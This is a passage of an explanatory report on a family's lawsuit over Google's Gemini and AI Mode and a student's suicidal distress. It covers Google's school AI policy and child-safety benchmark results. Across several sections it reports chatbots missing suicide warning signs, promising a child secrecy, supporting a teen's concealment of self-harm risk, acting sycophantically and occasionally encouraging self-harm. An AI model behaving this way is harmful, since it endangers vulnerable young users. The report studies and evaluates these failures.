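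The second option could matter a great deal for a student like Emma, because the months of conversation her family describes took place in open-ended chat. How much it would help depends on how Guided Learning responds when a student doing schoolwork writes that she wants to die. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google began offering Guided Learning in Classroom worldwide in November and planned to test it in Search at selected American schools.

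The policy was not yet in force in early December. Ross expects the account changes in early 2027, but *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google has set no effective date. The changes will apply only to school-managed accounts, so a student using a personal account at home will see no difference. Classroom, Docs and Drive will keep working at schools that refuse AI. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that students at those schools who try to search will see a message from their school that Search is unavailable.

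### Google's reason and the objections

TechRadar's *'Search and AI are deeply integrated'* takes its headline from Google's explanation for the condition. Google has used machine learning to rank results for years, and a search engine with no AI would be much worse. But schools are asking only for ordinary results without the written summaries and the chatbot. As Ross points out, deep integration does not show that such a version is technically impossible.

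There is good evidence that Google could turn off AI features for schools without disabling the rest of Search. In 2024 it added a "Web" filter that reduced a results page to links. Guided Learning, if it works as Ross reports, will replace open-ended chat while leaving the rest of Search available. Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that the Los Angeles school district has been using another company's app to block AI Overviews. Google may have sound reasons, such as cost, for not wanting to maintain a separate version for schools, but those would be business reasons rather than engineering ones.

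Los Angeles and New York, the two largest school districts in the country, had both restricted students' use of AI in September. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, told a committee meeting on November 13 that Google's policy was a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" and said the timing was no coincidence. *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* (Mills, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly to force AI into schools. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had maintained that monopoly illegally. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Schools Lawsuit* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that lawmakers including three House Democrats have since asked the commission and the Justice Department to investigate the school policy.

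"Hostage" overstates the position somewhat, since a district can switch to another search engine. But many of those have AI features of their own, which the district would have to check for every student at once. Under Google's policy, a school that wants no chatbot in Search can now ensure that by doing nothing, which it could not do when Emma was using AI Mode. But the school would then have to go without Google Search, and many schools will probably turn it on anyway to avoid that.

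The lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted Google's new policy, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*, writes that Emma's case pushed Google into the new defaults. The family appears to have filed on November 2. Phillips published his post on November 3, and Ross read about the policy in The New York Times at breakfast that day. The lawyers announced the case on November 4. Google could hardly have planned new controls for four products and a trial in schools overnight. It might have known that a lawsuit was coming, since lawyers often write to a company before they sue it, but no source shows that it did. The Associated Press instead connects the announcement to pushback from parents and educators, which had grown since August.

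### The class action in Texas

The lawsuit of December 1 directly challenges Google's school settings. Eight parents from eight states filed it in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas on behalf of 11 children. It is a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a much larger group, here American students and their parents. The defendants are Google LLC, Alphabet and DeepMind Technologies, Google's AI laboratory. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) lists four legal organizations behind the suit, including the EdTech Law Center, which also represents Emma's family. The two cases are therefore not independent evidence of a problem, though most of the plaintiffs are different.

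Stanciuc reports that the parents are not seeking money. They ask the court to make Google remove Gemini from Chromebooks, its school software and Search for K-12 students. If the judge refuses, they want Gemini turned off by default and available only with a parent's verified consent.

Much of their complaint is about learning. They allege that Gemini makes cheating effortless and weakens children's thinking, and that Google has put it in so many places, including a dedicated key on Chromebook keyboards, that administrators struggle to find all the settings that control it. In KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026), one of the eight, a parent in Berkeley, California, says teachers have to "play Whack-a-Mole" as new features appear. The safety allegations overlap more with Emma's case. The parents cite a child-safety benchmark called KORA. They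 say Gemini 3 Flash, the model that Emma's family blames, scored 24% on it, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 70% and 73%.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms", Stanciuc reports. This was already broadly true of the Gemini app when Emma was at school, and her school used that control to block the app. But it could block AI Mode only by giving up Search as well. The November policy will keep that trade-off and change only the default setting.

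The reply also does not address the parents' fallback request, which would give the final decision to families rather than schools. Under that rule, Google would have needed explicit consent from Emma's parents before she could use AI Mode on her school account. They could still have agreed without expecting any harm, as parents often do with school forms, but they would at least have known that the chatbot was there.

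## Tests of Gemini and AI Mode with simulated child users

The 24% score that the Texas parents cite for Gemini 3 Flash comes from KORA, a benchmark, or fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. Emma's family also relies on it, and the EdTech Law Center describes KORA as an independent, nonprofit research initiative. Common Sense Media tested AI Mode, the product Emma allegedly used, rather than the underlying model. Both tests simulated child users. KORA has an AI play the child, while Common Sense Media's researchers typed messages into Google accounts with registered ages of 11 and 15.

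### How KORA tests a model

KORA covers 25 risks, including cheating on schoolwork, growing attached to the AI, and getting bad replies about mental health. For each risk, an AI model writes short outlines of situations where the risk might arise, varying the child's age group and motivation. The default settings produce 6,000 outlines. An AI then expands each outline into a full scenario, with a background for the child, and a further check removes faulty scenarios.

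According to KORA's technical documentation from May 2026, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek plays the child in the test. It sends three messages, and the model under test answers each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reads the conversation and grades its safety as failing, adequate or exemplary. It also grades seven patterns of behavior, such as giving in to the child or directing her to a trusted adult.

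An AI judge makes it affordable to grade thousands of conversations by the same standard, but any blind spot in GPT-5.2 will affect every score. GPT-5.2 might also favor models from its own company, OpenAI. The group apgard, which built a benchmark for young people's mental well-being on KORA's software, avoids this by never letting a model judge itself. KORA's results, in which Anthropic's models generally beat OpenAI's, show no obvious sign of such favoritism.

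KORA tested every model twice, once with no information about the user and once with an instruction giving the child's age. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that all 32 models did better when they had the age, by an average of 26 percentage points. The gain was only 14 points in the category covering psychological and emotional safety. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) also found in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* that models gave simulated children aged 7 to 11 better replies when told the child's age.

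Google's rules for school accounts would normally have marked Emma as under 18, but Google has not said whether AI Mode passed that information to the model. If it did, Gemini may have responded better to her than it did in the KORA tests that gave no age.

### The complaint's figures

According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites KORA as finding that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health appropriately 7% of the time. Neither figure appears in Herlin's article or in KORA's technical documentation. Herlin does write that the Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is presumably the predecessor the lawyers mean.

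The size of the fall is less clear because "33% lower" could mean a fall of one third or of 33 percentage points. If Gemini 3 Flash scored 24%, as the Texas parents say, its predecessor scored about 36% on the first reading and 57% on the second. A score of 36% would already have been weak, while 57% would have been fairly average. The larger fall would help the family much more, since it would suggest that Google replaced a considerably safer model with a very poor one.

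The 7% figure probably comes from a small number of tests. The lawyers say in their press release that Gemini 3 Flash received failing marks on "dozens of metrics" related to youth mental health and passed only three. Three passes would be 7% of about 43 tests, so the two statements probably describe the same result, with each "metric" being one conversation. If so, the sample is small enough that the model's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Even 19% is below the 28% average that Herlin reports for mental health across all 32 models. The lawyers' figure is therefore plausible, and a larger test would probably support their broader point that Gemini 3 Flash did badly in this area.

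Most of its rivals also did badly. The average model failed in nearly half of KORA's scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's six models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for those of the French company Mistral. Herlin puts Google in the trailing group with Mistral and xAI.

The Texas parents' comparison may be accurate, but they chose a strong competitor for Gemini 3 Flash, an OpenAI model that scored 73%, well above that company's median. Herlin reports a gap of 53 points between OpenAI's best and worst models, so if 73% was the best score, the worst was about 20%, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash's score.

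Newer models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's scores rose nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. Scores for xAI's Grok fell about 11 points over three releases. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* says Google released that model on May 19, 2026. This was apparently after Herlin wrote, so her results cannot show whether Google reversed its decline.

The tests also came too late to directly support the family's allegation that executives knew before releasing Gemini 3 Flash that it was dangerous. Google released the model on December 17, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash*, and Herlin's article cites a February 2026 survey.

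Google's models did much better on another benchmark, CARE, which tests replies to people who are self-harming or in a mental-health crisis. Koetsier, in *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test*, reports that Gemini 3 was the first major model to get a perfect score. He probably means Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released a month before Gemini 3 Flash, so the two results may not conflict. They could also differ because the tests measure different things. Sending a suicidal person to a hotline is easier than handling a teenager's mental health well over several messages, especially if she never says outright that she is in danger.

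### Common Sense Media's tests of Google Search

Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode from May 19 to July 1, 2026. It recorded 2,624 interactions, 652 of them about mental health. The rest covered subjects such as homework, accuracy and deepfakes. Some tests were single searches, and others were a series of related messages in one session.

The accounts were all personal accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area, with SafeSearch on. Robbie Torney, who led the work, called this the safest version of Search available, according to Klein's *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (2026). The researchers did not report testing a school account like Emma's, but they found no meaningful difference between the 11-year-old's account and the 15-year-old's.

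For each feature, the testers identified 214 messages that clearly called for a hotline or a medical referral, then counted how often the feature gave one. Common Sense Media's minimum standard is 95%.

| Type of message | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All messages clearly calling for a referral | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% when explicit, about 50% when indirect | 96% |
| Signs of psychosis | 47% | 89% |
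| Drug or alcohol problems | 63% | 77% |
| Signs of an eating disorder | 38% | 65% |

The result most relevant to Emma, on suicidal thoughts, was better for Google than the headlines suggested. AI Mode gave a crisis referral in 96% of cases, just above the standard. Common Sense Media rated AI Mode and AI Overviews together as an "unacceptable" risk and reported that they had failed all five of its tests for severe harm, including suicide, but it attributed the suicide failure to AI Overviews. If AI Mode performed anywhere near as well the previous winter, Emma probably saw crisis referrals.

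The researchers included self-harm in their tests, but the findings do not give a separate rate for it. This gap is important because one of the most serious allegations in the complaint is that Gemini helped Emma hide self-harm.

AI Mode did better partly because it made more use of earlier messages. In one test, a researcher searched for advice on extreme weight loss, then asked about a mark on the skin that can be a sign of an eating disorder. AI Overviews listed ordinary skin conditions, while AI Mode connected the mark to the earlier searches and urged the user to get emergency care. This weakens one possible excuse for Google, because by the summer of 2026, at least, AI Mode could recognize danger from a combination of messages that might each look harmless.

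The responses were less reliable when a message only hinted at suicide. When a researcher wrote of feeling like a burden to the family, AI Mode wrote no reply and showed only a list of links, two of which led to forums where people discussed suicidal thoughts. AI Overviews did worse when a researcher asked how a parent could get into an email account after the user was "gone". It explained how to set up that access, mentioned doing so while the user was still alive, and did not include a crisis referral.

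A referral is also only part of a good response. After a user disclosed a crisis, AI Mode did not regularly hand the conversation over to a person or make the user stop, and the user could move on to another topic. Common Sense Media found that the Gemini app, which Emma's school had blocked, did try to hand users over to people and ended some harmful conversations. But Torney writes that the same testers rated the app's school version "High Risk" in January 2026 and called its mental-health behavior unsafe. It might therefore not have protected Emma either.

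Across about 500 messages about romance, loneliness and relying too much on AI, Gemini and AI Mode generally turned down affection and encouraged users to seek human company. So Gemini may well have given Emma a sensible answer when she asked how to stop talking to it. But AI Mode also often ended its replies with an offer to continue, and it told one tester, "your secret is completely safe here!" That line came from a test of romantic attachment, so it doesn't prove that AI Mode helped anyone hide self-harm. It is still an alarming thing to tell a child, because the 988 Lifeline warns helpers against promising secrecy.

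### Google's objections

Google told several news outlets that it could not reproduce many of the replies and that the researchers had used a "narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". It told Education Week that its own tests had produced better answers. Google does not publish safety results for these features by age group, according to Common Sense Media, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of tests.

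Google argued that it could be harmful to assume that a user who sees no point in doing anything is in crisis. The company has a reasonable point about ambiguity, since such a user might be suicidal, depressed or having a bad week. Even one of the statements that Common Sense Media classed as explicit used a coded spelling, which a person could easily miss. Common Sense Media responds that offering a crisis line to someone who does not need it causes no harm, while failing to offer it to someone who does can be fatal. That is persuasive for a brief offer of help, though a child who sees the same hotline after every sad remark may learn to ignore it.

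Ambiguity is a much weaker defense where AI Overviews missed plain statements of suicidal intent. It would also help Google little in Emma's case if AI Mode received the sentence about her own funeral that the complaint quotes.

Google also objected to the report's criticism of Search for showing links instead of a written answer, according to *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026). Google says its AI features write an answer only when the company is confident in the answer's quality. Common Sense Media agrees that withholding an answer can be right, but objects to leaving a child with unvetted links instead of showing Search's existing crisis panel.

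Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which ran the tests, receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, both tied to competitors of Google. Common Sense Media (2026) says that its institute has complete editorial independence. It has also criticized Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots, although it rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk, better than most of the products it has reviewed. The funding is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, but it does not account for the replies that the researchers recorded.

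### Why the results are hard to reproduce

A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, because a model's word choice is usually partly random. AI Mode also draws on web pages, and Search takes the user's location into account. When Common Sense Media's researchers repeated history questions word for word, 43% of the repeats produced answers that differed in accuracy, depth or perspective.

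Repeating a test a few times can therefore miss a common failure. AI Mode left out a needed referral in 23% of the clear cases. If that were the chance of failure for every clear-case message, someone who tried one message three times would have a 46% chance of getting the referral each time, and might conclude that the original report was wrong. To check the result reliably, Google would need to run the full set of messages many times and compare the overall rates.

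Common Sense Media says it often ran the same message or variants of it several times, and that its findings do not depend on individual messages. It also treats the inconsistency itself as a fault, writing that in conversations with such high stakes, "some homogeneity is preferable to variability." This is right, because a child in danger sees only the answer she happens to get.

Google was also changing the product. In May 2026 it added the chat box that connects AI Overviews to AI Mode, and it released Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day the tests began. Common Sense Media showed Google a draft of its findings before publication, and Google said it had made changes to address some of the messages in the report. If Google tried those messages after making the changes, a better reply would show that the fix had worked but would not disprove the earlier failure.

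### From these tests to Emma's conversations

KORA's 7% and Common Sense Media's 96% measure different things. KORA tested a model, which takes in text and produces text. Common Sense Media tested AI Mode, a product that combines a model with Google's instructions, web results, safety filters and any data it has about the user. A filter can add a hotline number to a conversation even when the model is responding badly. Common Sense Media would count that as a successful referral, while KORA's judge, which reads the whole conversation, might still give it a failing grade. The tests also took place at different times, and probably on different models.

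A product can also be less safe than its model. AI Mode's links to suicide forums, for example, came from Search and could not have appeared in a test of the model alone. KORA has since used its KORA Apps method to test 11 popular AI apps through the screens children see. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations failed, and that the apps' settings often looked safer than their conversations. Lessons from one kind of test may not apply to the other. How often a model suggested a trusted adult was the best predictor of its safety score in the test of models, but in the test of apps it was a weaker predictor than whether the app flattered the child.

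These tests measure how often a certain kind of failure occurs under set conditions, so they cannot establish what Gemini told Emma. As eWeek points out, that rate also differs from how often children encounter such failures. The researchers chose many of their messages because they were difficult or dangerous, whereas most children's searches are neither. According to KORA, a low score is a sign of risk, "not proof of harm to any one child." Common Sense Media acknowledges in *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* that the most basic questions about how to run such tests remain unsettled.

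The tests still help in judging whether the family's account is plausible, because they make it hard to argue that Google's safeguards would have stopped every harmful reply.

The tests differ most from Emma's case in the length of the conversations. KORA's simulated child sends three messages, while Emma allegedly exchanged thousands a month. KORA acknowledges that short conversations miss what develops over weeks, such as a growing attachment to the AI. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, the quality of replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale over several messages. Those simulated children were younger than Emma, and their conversations were still far shorter than hers.

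If AI Mode misses 4% of messages about suicidal thoughts, a child who sends 100 of them over several months should expect about four failures and has less than a 2% chance of having none. This calculation assumes that each reply is independent of the others, which is unrealistic within one conversation. A chatbot that has recognized a crisis may keep responding safely for the rest of the session, or one bad reply may lead to more. Three messages are too few to tell which is more common.

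## Research on long chatbot conversations and on young people in distress

Chatbots generally respond well when a message about suicide is explicit and comes at the start of a conversation. Researchers have found many more failures when the user only hints at the danger or keeps pressing.

### Direct questions and plain disclosures

In October 2024, Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), they put each question to each chatbot 100 times and checked whether the replies answered it directly.

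None of the chatbots directly answered a question at the highest risk level. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reports that there were six such questions, so Gemini gave no direct answer in any of its 600 attempts. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, but Gemini sometimes declined them.

That is good evidence of caution, but 600 attempts cannot rule out rare failures. A chatbot that failed once in every 200 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 600 without a failure. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds* reports that the model tested was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much older than the Gemini 3 Flash model that Emma's family blames.

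Knowing what to write to a suicidal person also takes more skill than declining a dangerous question. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had three models rate possible replies to suicidal remarks and compared their ratings with experts'. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst. According to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, it scored about as well as untrained school staff, while Claude scored better than trained mental-health professionals.

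In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 to test what happens after a crisis referral. Each conversation began with a statement of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot suggested outside help, the scripted user turned it down, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

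The chatbots' first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of the conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped suggesting outside help as soon as the user declined it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. But Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to those refusals, compared with 100% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 988 Lifeline's guidance calls for both continuing to suggest outside help and asking about safety.

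Google's models also differed from one another. After the tenth refusal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still recommending help in 4% of conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99%. With a gap this large, neither result is a good guide to Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers did not test.

These results also suggest why a referral might not have helped Emma. Only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek outside help asked what was stopping them from doing so. That question would have been useful to Emma, who had written that no one knew how ill she was.

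### Simulated teenagers who hint or push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 who might hint at danger, decline help or argue with a refusal. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, each lasting up to 20 exchanges. At chosen points the researchers copied a conversation and had the teenager respond differently in each copy, to compare, for example, a teenager who accepted a refusal with one who pushed back. A second AI model graded the replies on 22 safety criteria.

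Without added instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate of the 18 chatbots, 62.4%. When the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest rate, 43.6%. The overall rates were 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. These figures are high partly because failing a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as failing it for the whole scenario.

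Gemini 3.8 Flash had also been one of the most persistent chatbots in the tests by Nepal and colleagues, and still recommended help after ten refusals in 89% of conversations. A model can evidently repeat a referral reliably and still respond badly to a troubled teenager in other ways.

Some of the failures resemble the allegations about Emma. Chatbots responded inadequately to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of relevant cases, and to self-harm in about 75%. Telling them the user's age barely changed either figure. Even when told the age, they failed the criterion on diagnosing mental illness 60% of the time, and pushback from the teenager raised that failure rate by about 10 percentage points. In one published example, a chatbot supported a teenager's secrecy despite a risk of self-harm.

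The percentages for individual criteria are rough because clinicians checked the AI judge on only 30 conversations and no real teenagers took part. But a chatbot that misses half of the indirect warning signs, or even somewhat fewer, would be a poor safeguard.

### How safeguards could weaken

In August 2025, more than three months before Emma began using AI Mode heavily, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

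OpenAI later reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Neither statement is about Gemini, but the likely causes of the problem could affect any chatbot that runs on a language model.

Earlier messages in a conversation shape later replies. The model does not change during the conversation, but it generates each reply as a likely continuation of the conversation so far, including its own replies. A disclosure of suicidal thoughts dominates that text if it is the only message, but it is a small part after 200 messages about school, music and friends. The model's earlier replies also set a pattern. If it has already suggested songs for a funeral, suggesting more fits that pattern better than refusing does. In a very long conversation, the product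 may also drop or summarize the oldest messages, and the disclosure could be lost.

Models also tend to agree with users, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. One reason is that companies train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them.

Chatbots can give overly agreeable advice more often when they know more about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave the students' histories to five models and asked for personal advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave overly agreeable advice 45% more often when it had a memory profile, a summary of what the student had told the chatbot. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

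In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) identified one way that memory can cause this. The systems they tested saved users' mistaken beliefs but discarded the corrections. In a case like Emma's, such a system might record that the user was severely depressed but lose the advice to see a doctor. AI Mode may not have had this kind of memory on Emma's account, since Google's older history setting was not available to school users under 18. Her earlier messages could still have encouraged agreement within a single conversation.

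Messages that each look harmless can also signal risk when read together, but a filter that scores each message separately will pass all of them. A model that reads the whole conversation could connect them, as AI Mode did in Common Sense Media's test about extreme weight loss, but it may not. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write out before replying. At the start of a conversation, about 30% of the warning signs appeared in the reasoning without the model treating them as a risk.

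Longer conversations can help too, because they give the model more evidence. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that a model acknowledged the risk in only 27% of first replies to a mention of past suicidal thoughts, but the odds that it would do so rose by 62% with roughly every two further turns. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* that the course of a conversation made models worse than clinicians at detecting suicidal thoughts. Both results could be right, because a series of disclosures makes the danger more obvious, while long stretches about other things can hide it.

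The subject of a conversation may matter as much as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports experiments in which messages disclosing emotional vulnerability tended to move models away from their usual character as a helpful assistant, while requests for technical explanations kept them in it. The most recent message had the strongest effect. If Gemini behaves the same way, it could have stayed in that character more reliably when Emma asked about homework in the afternoon than when she confided in it at midnight.

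### Experiments on longer conversations

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether one bad reply leads to more. They had nine chatbots, including two Gemini 2.5 models, hold a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with simulated users who had conditions such as depression. Ratings of concerning behavior rose as the conversations went on. The researchers then returned to the first seriously concerning reply, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue.

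After one bad reply was corrected, the chatbots' later replies were safer than in an unaltered copy of the same conversation. The difference was small, about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and lasted for at least five exchanges. So bad replies make further bad replies more likely, but much of the danger remains after one is corrected.

The rise over time is harder to interpret because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to seek out failures. Later messages were probably harder to answer well, so length alone may not explain the worse replies. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two other models in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with a simulated patient. The models first overstepped a limit after an average of 9.21 exchanges when the patient followed a fixed plan, and after 4.64 when the patient adapted to each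 model's weaknesses. The most common fault was an absolute promise, such as telling the patient that everything would certainly be fine, which is much less serious than what Emma's family alleges.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), which covers a similar setting, reports the largest decline. In its longest conversations, safety fell to as low as 15% when the user kept up the pressure. A distressed child can create some of the same pressure without meaning to, by asking again after a refusal or insisting that no one else would understand.

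Most of these experiments tested models without the filters and instructions of a finished product. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of several chatbots. They ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each with six simulated people, one of them a 13-year-old girl. An AI judge marked each harmful behavior, such as discouraging professional care or validating a harmful belief.

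| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |

Gemini recognized the danger in nearly every conversation, so its failures came mostly from how it responded. Its failure rate was 28% when the user described a suicide plan and 43% when the user had only passive thoughts of death. In the conversations about passive thoughts, its most common fault was taking the place of human contact. Harmful instructions were uncommon, but the judge flagged them about six times in the public product's 60 conversations about planning.

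These experiments support the idea that safeguards can weaken, but none covers months of daily use, so they don't show how much safeguards would weaken in a case like Emma's.

### A small failure rate over thousands of replies

Heavy use makes a harmful reply more likely even if the safeguards never weaken. Suppose that each reply to a risk-related message has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, and that every reply is independent of the others. The chance that one reply is safe is then 0.999. The chance that *n* replies are all safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one failure is:

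1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

This gives about a 39% chance of at least one failure in 500 replies, and about 95% in 3,000. The average number of failures would be 0.5 in 500 replies and 3 in 3,000.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the 0.1% is not an estimate for Gemini. The number of Emma's messages about suicide or self-harm is not publicly known. The experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues also suggests that real failures are not independent. If failures came in runs of three at the same average rate, the chance of any failure in 3,000 replies would fall to about 63%, but a child who saw one would see several. If the failure rate rose as conversations grew longer, the chance would be higher than the simple formula gives.

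Google could argue that one terrible reply among 3,000 is consistent with a very reliable product. The family could answer that a company offering a chatbot to millions of students should expect such replies to reach some of them. The number of harmful replies in the record would help decide between these arguments. Thirty in 3,000 would be a failure rate of 1%, which would be hard to call a rare accident.

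### Surveys of young people who confide in chatbots

Many other young people have discussed their feelings with an AI, as Emma did. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* describes the first nationally representative American survey on the subject, from early 2025. About 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked an AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Mock and colleagues put the figure for teenagers and young adults at nearly one in five by 2026.

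Many young people in distress had few alternatives to a chatbot. About 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had an episode of major depression in the year before a 2025 survey, and 40% of those received no mental-health care. A chatbot is free, always available and easier to approach than a counselor.

*Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) reports a survey of 362 adolescents in India, 27% of whom had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or problems. Of those, 79% found it helpful. This is weak evidence of benefit, because a teenager may find a reply helpful because it agrees with her, and the young people most harmed may be the least likely to answer a survey.

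There is less clinical evidence, and little of it concerns minors. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a randomized trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. That chatbot was designed for therapy, whereas AI Mode is a search feature, so the trial does not show that Gemini would help a 13-year-old.

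Moore and colleagues also studied harm, using 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots involved delusions. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots often acknowledged the users' feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm.

These were real conversations, some of them thousands of messages long, which makes them more like Emma's than any simulation. But the researchers had sought out people who reported being harmed, so their data can show what happens when conversations go badly, but not how often that happens or whether the chatbot made the person ill. A review of psychiatric case notes that they cite has a similar limit, because it found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role but did not compare them with similar patients who had not used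 a chatbot.

### Heavy use and worsening distress

A child's distress and her use of a chatbot can rise together for several reasons. The chatbot may be making her worse. She may be using it more because she already feels worse (reverse causation). Or something else, such as bullying, a lost friendship or poor sleep, may be causing both (confounding). These causes can also combine. A lonely girl might turn to a chatbot, stay up late talking to it, feel worse the next day and turn to it again.

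Reverse causation is a serious possibility, because vulnerable children seem especially drawn to chatbots. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that using a chatbot was like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help, 50% said so. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a warm, personal style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

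*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites surveys in which 28% of American teenagers used a chatbot every day and 20% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide. If the two were unrelated, nearly 6% of teenagers would still fall into both groups by chance. Among that many teenagers, some would become suicidal during a period of heavy chatbot use even if chatbots were harmless.

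A randomized trial would separate these explanations most reliably, because random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what is being tested. No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal children to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous. But researchers could randomly assign schools to different levels of protection, such as open-ended chat or a tutoring mode, with or without enforced breaks. Trained staff would have to be ready to help any student in danger.

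Such a trial would need about 6,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in suicidal thoughts from 20% of students to 18%. It would need more if researchers assigned whole schools rather than individual students, since students at the same school tend to resemble one another.

A cheaper design would follow the same children for a year, measuring their mood every week and taking their chatbot use from the company's logs instead of asking them to remember it. If a child's use usually rose before her mood fell, that would support the view that chatbots do harm, while the opposite order would suggest that low mood leads to more chatbot use. In either case, something else could still be causing both changes. Researchers could partly address that by comparing schools that gained or lost access to a chatbot on different dates, as long as the schools had not chosen those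 dates because of their students' mental health.

Even an excellent study would estimate an average effect. Chatbots could help most teenagers who confide in them and still badly harm a few, so neither an average benefit nor an average harm would establish whether Gemini injured Emma. Her own records are better evidence because they show the order of events, including how she was sleeping, what she wrote before December and how her mood changed after particular replies.

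## Other lawsuits over chatbot conversations and suicide

Public accounts of Emma's case quote her messages but none of Gemini's replies. The families in three earlier lawsuits published some of what the chatbots wrote. Those cases involve Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. All three users died. As in Emma's case, the families' lawyers chose which messages to make public.

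### Gavalas v. Google

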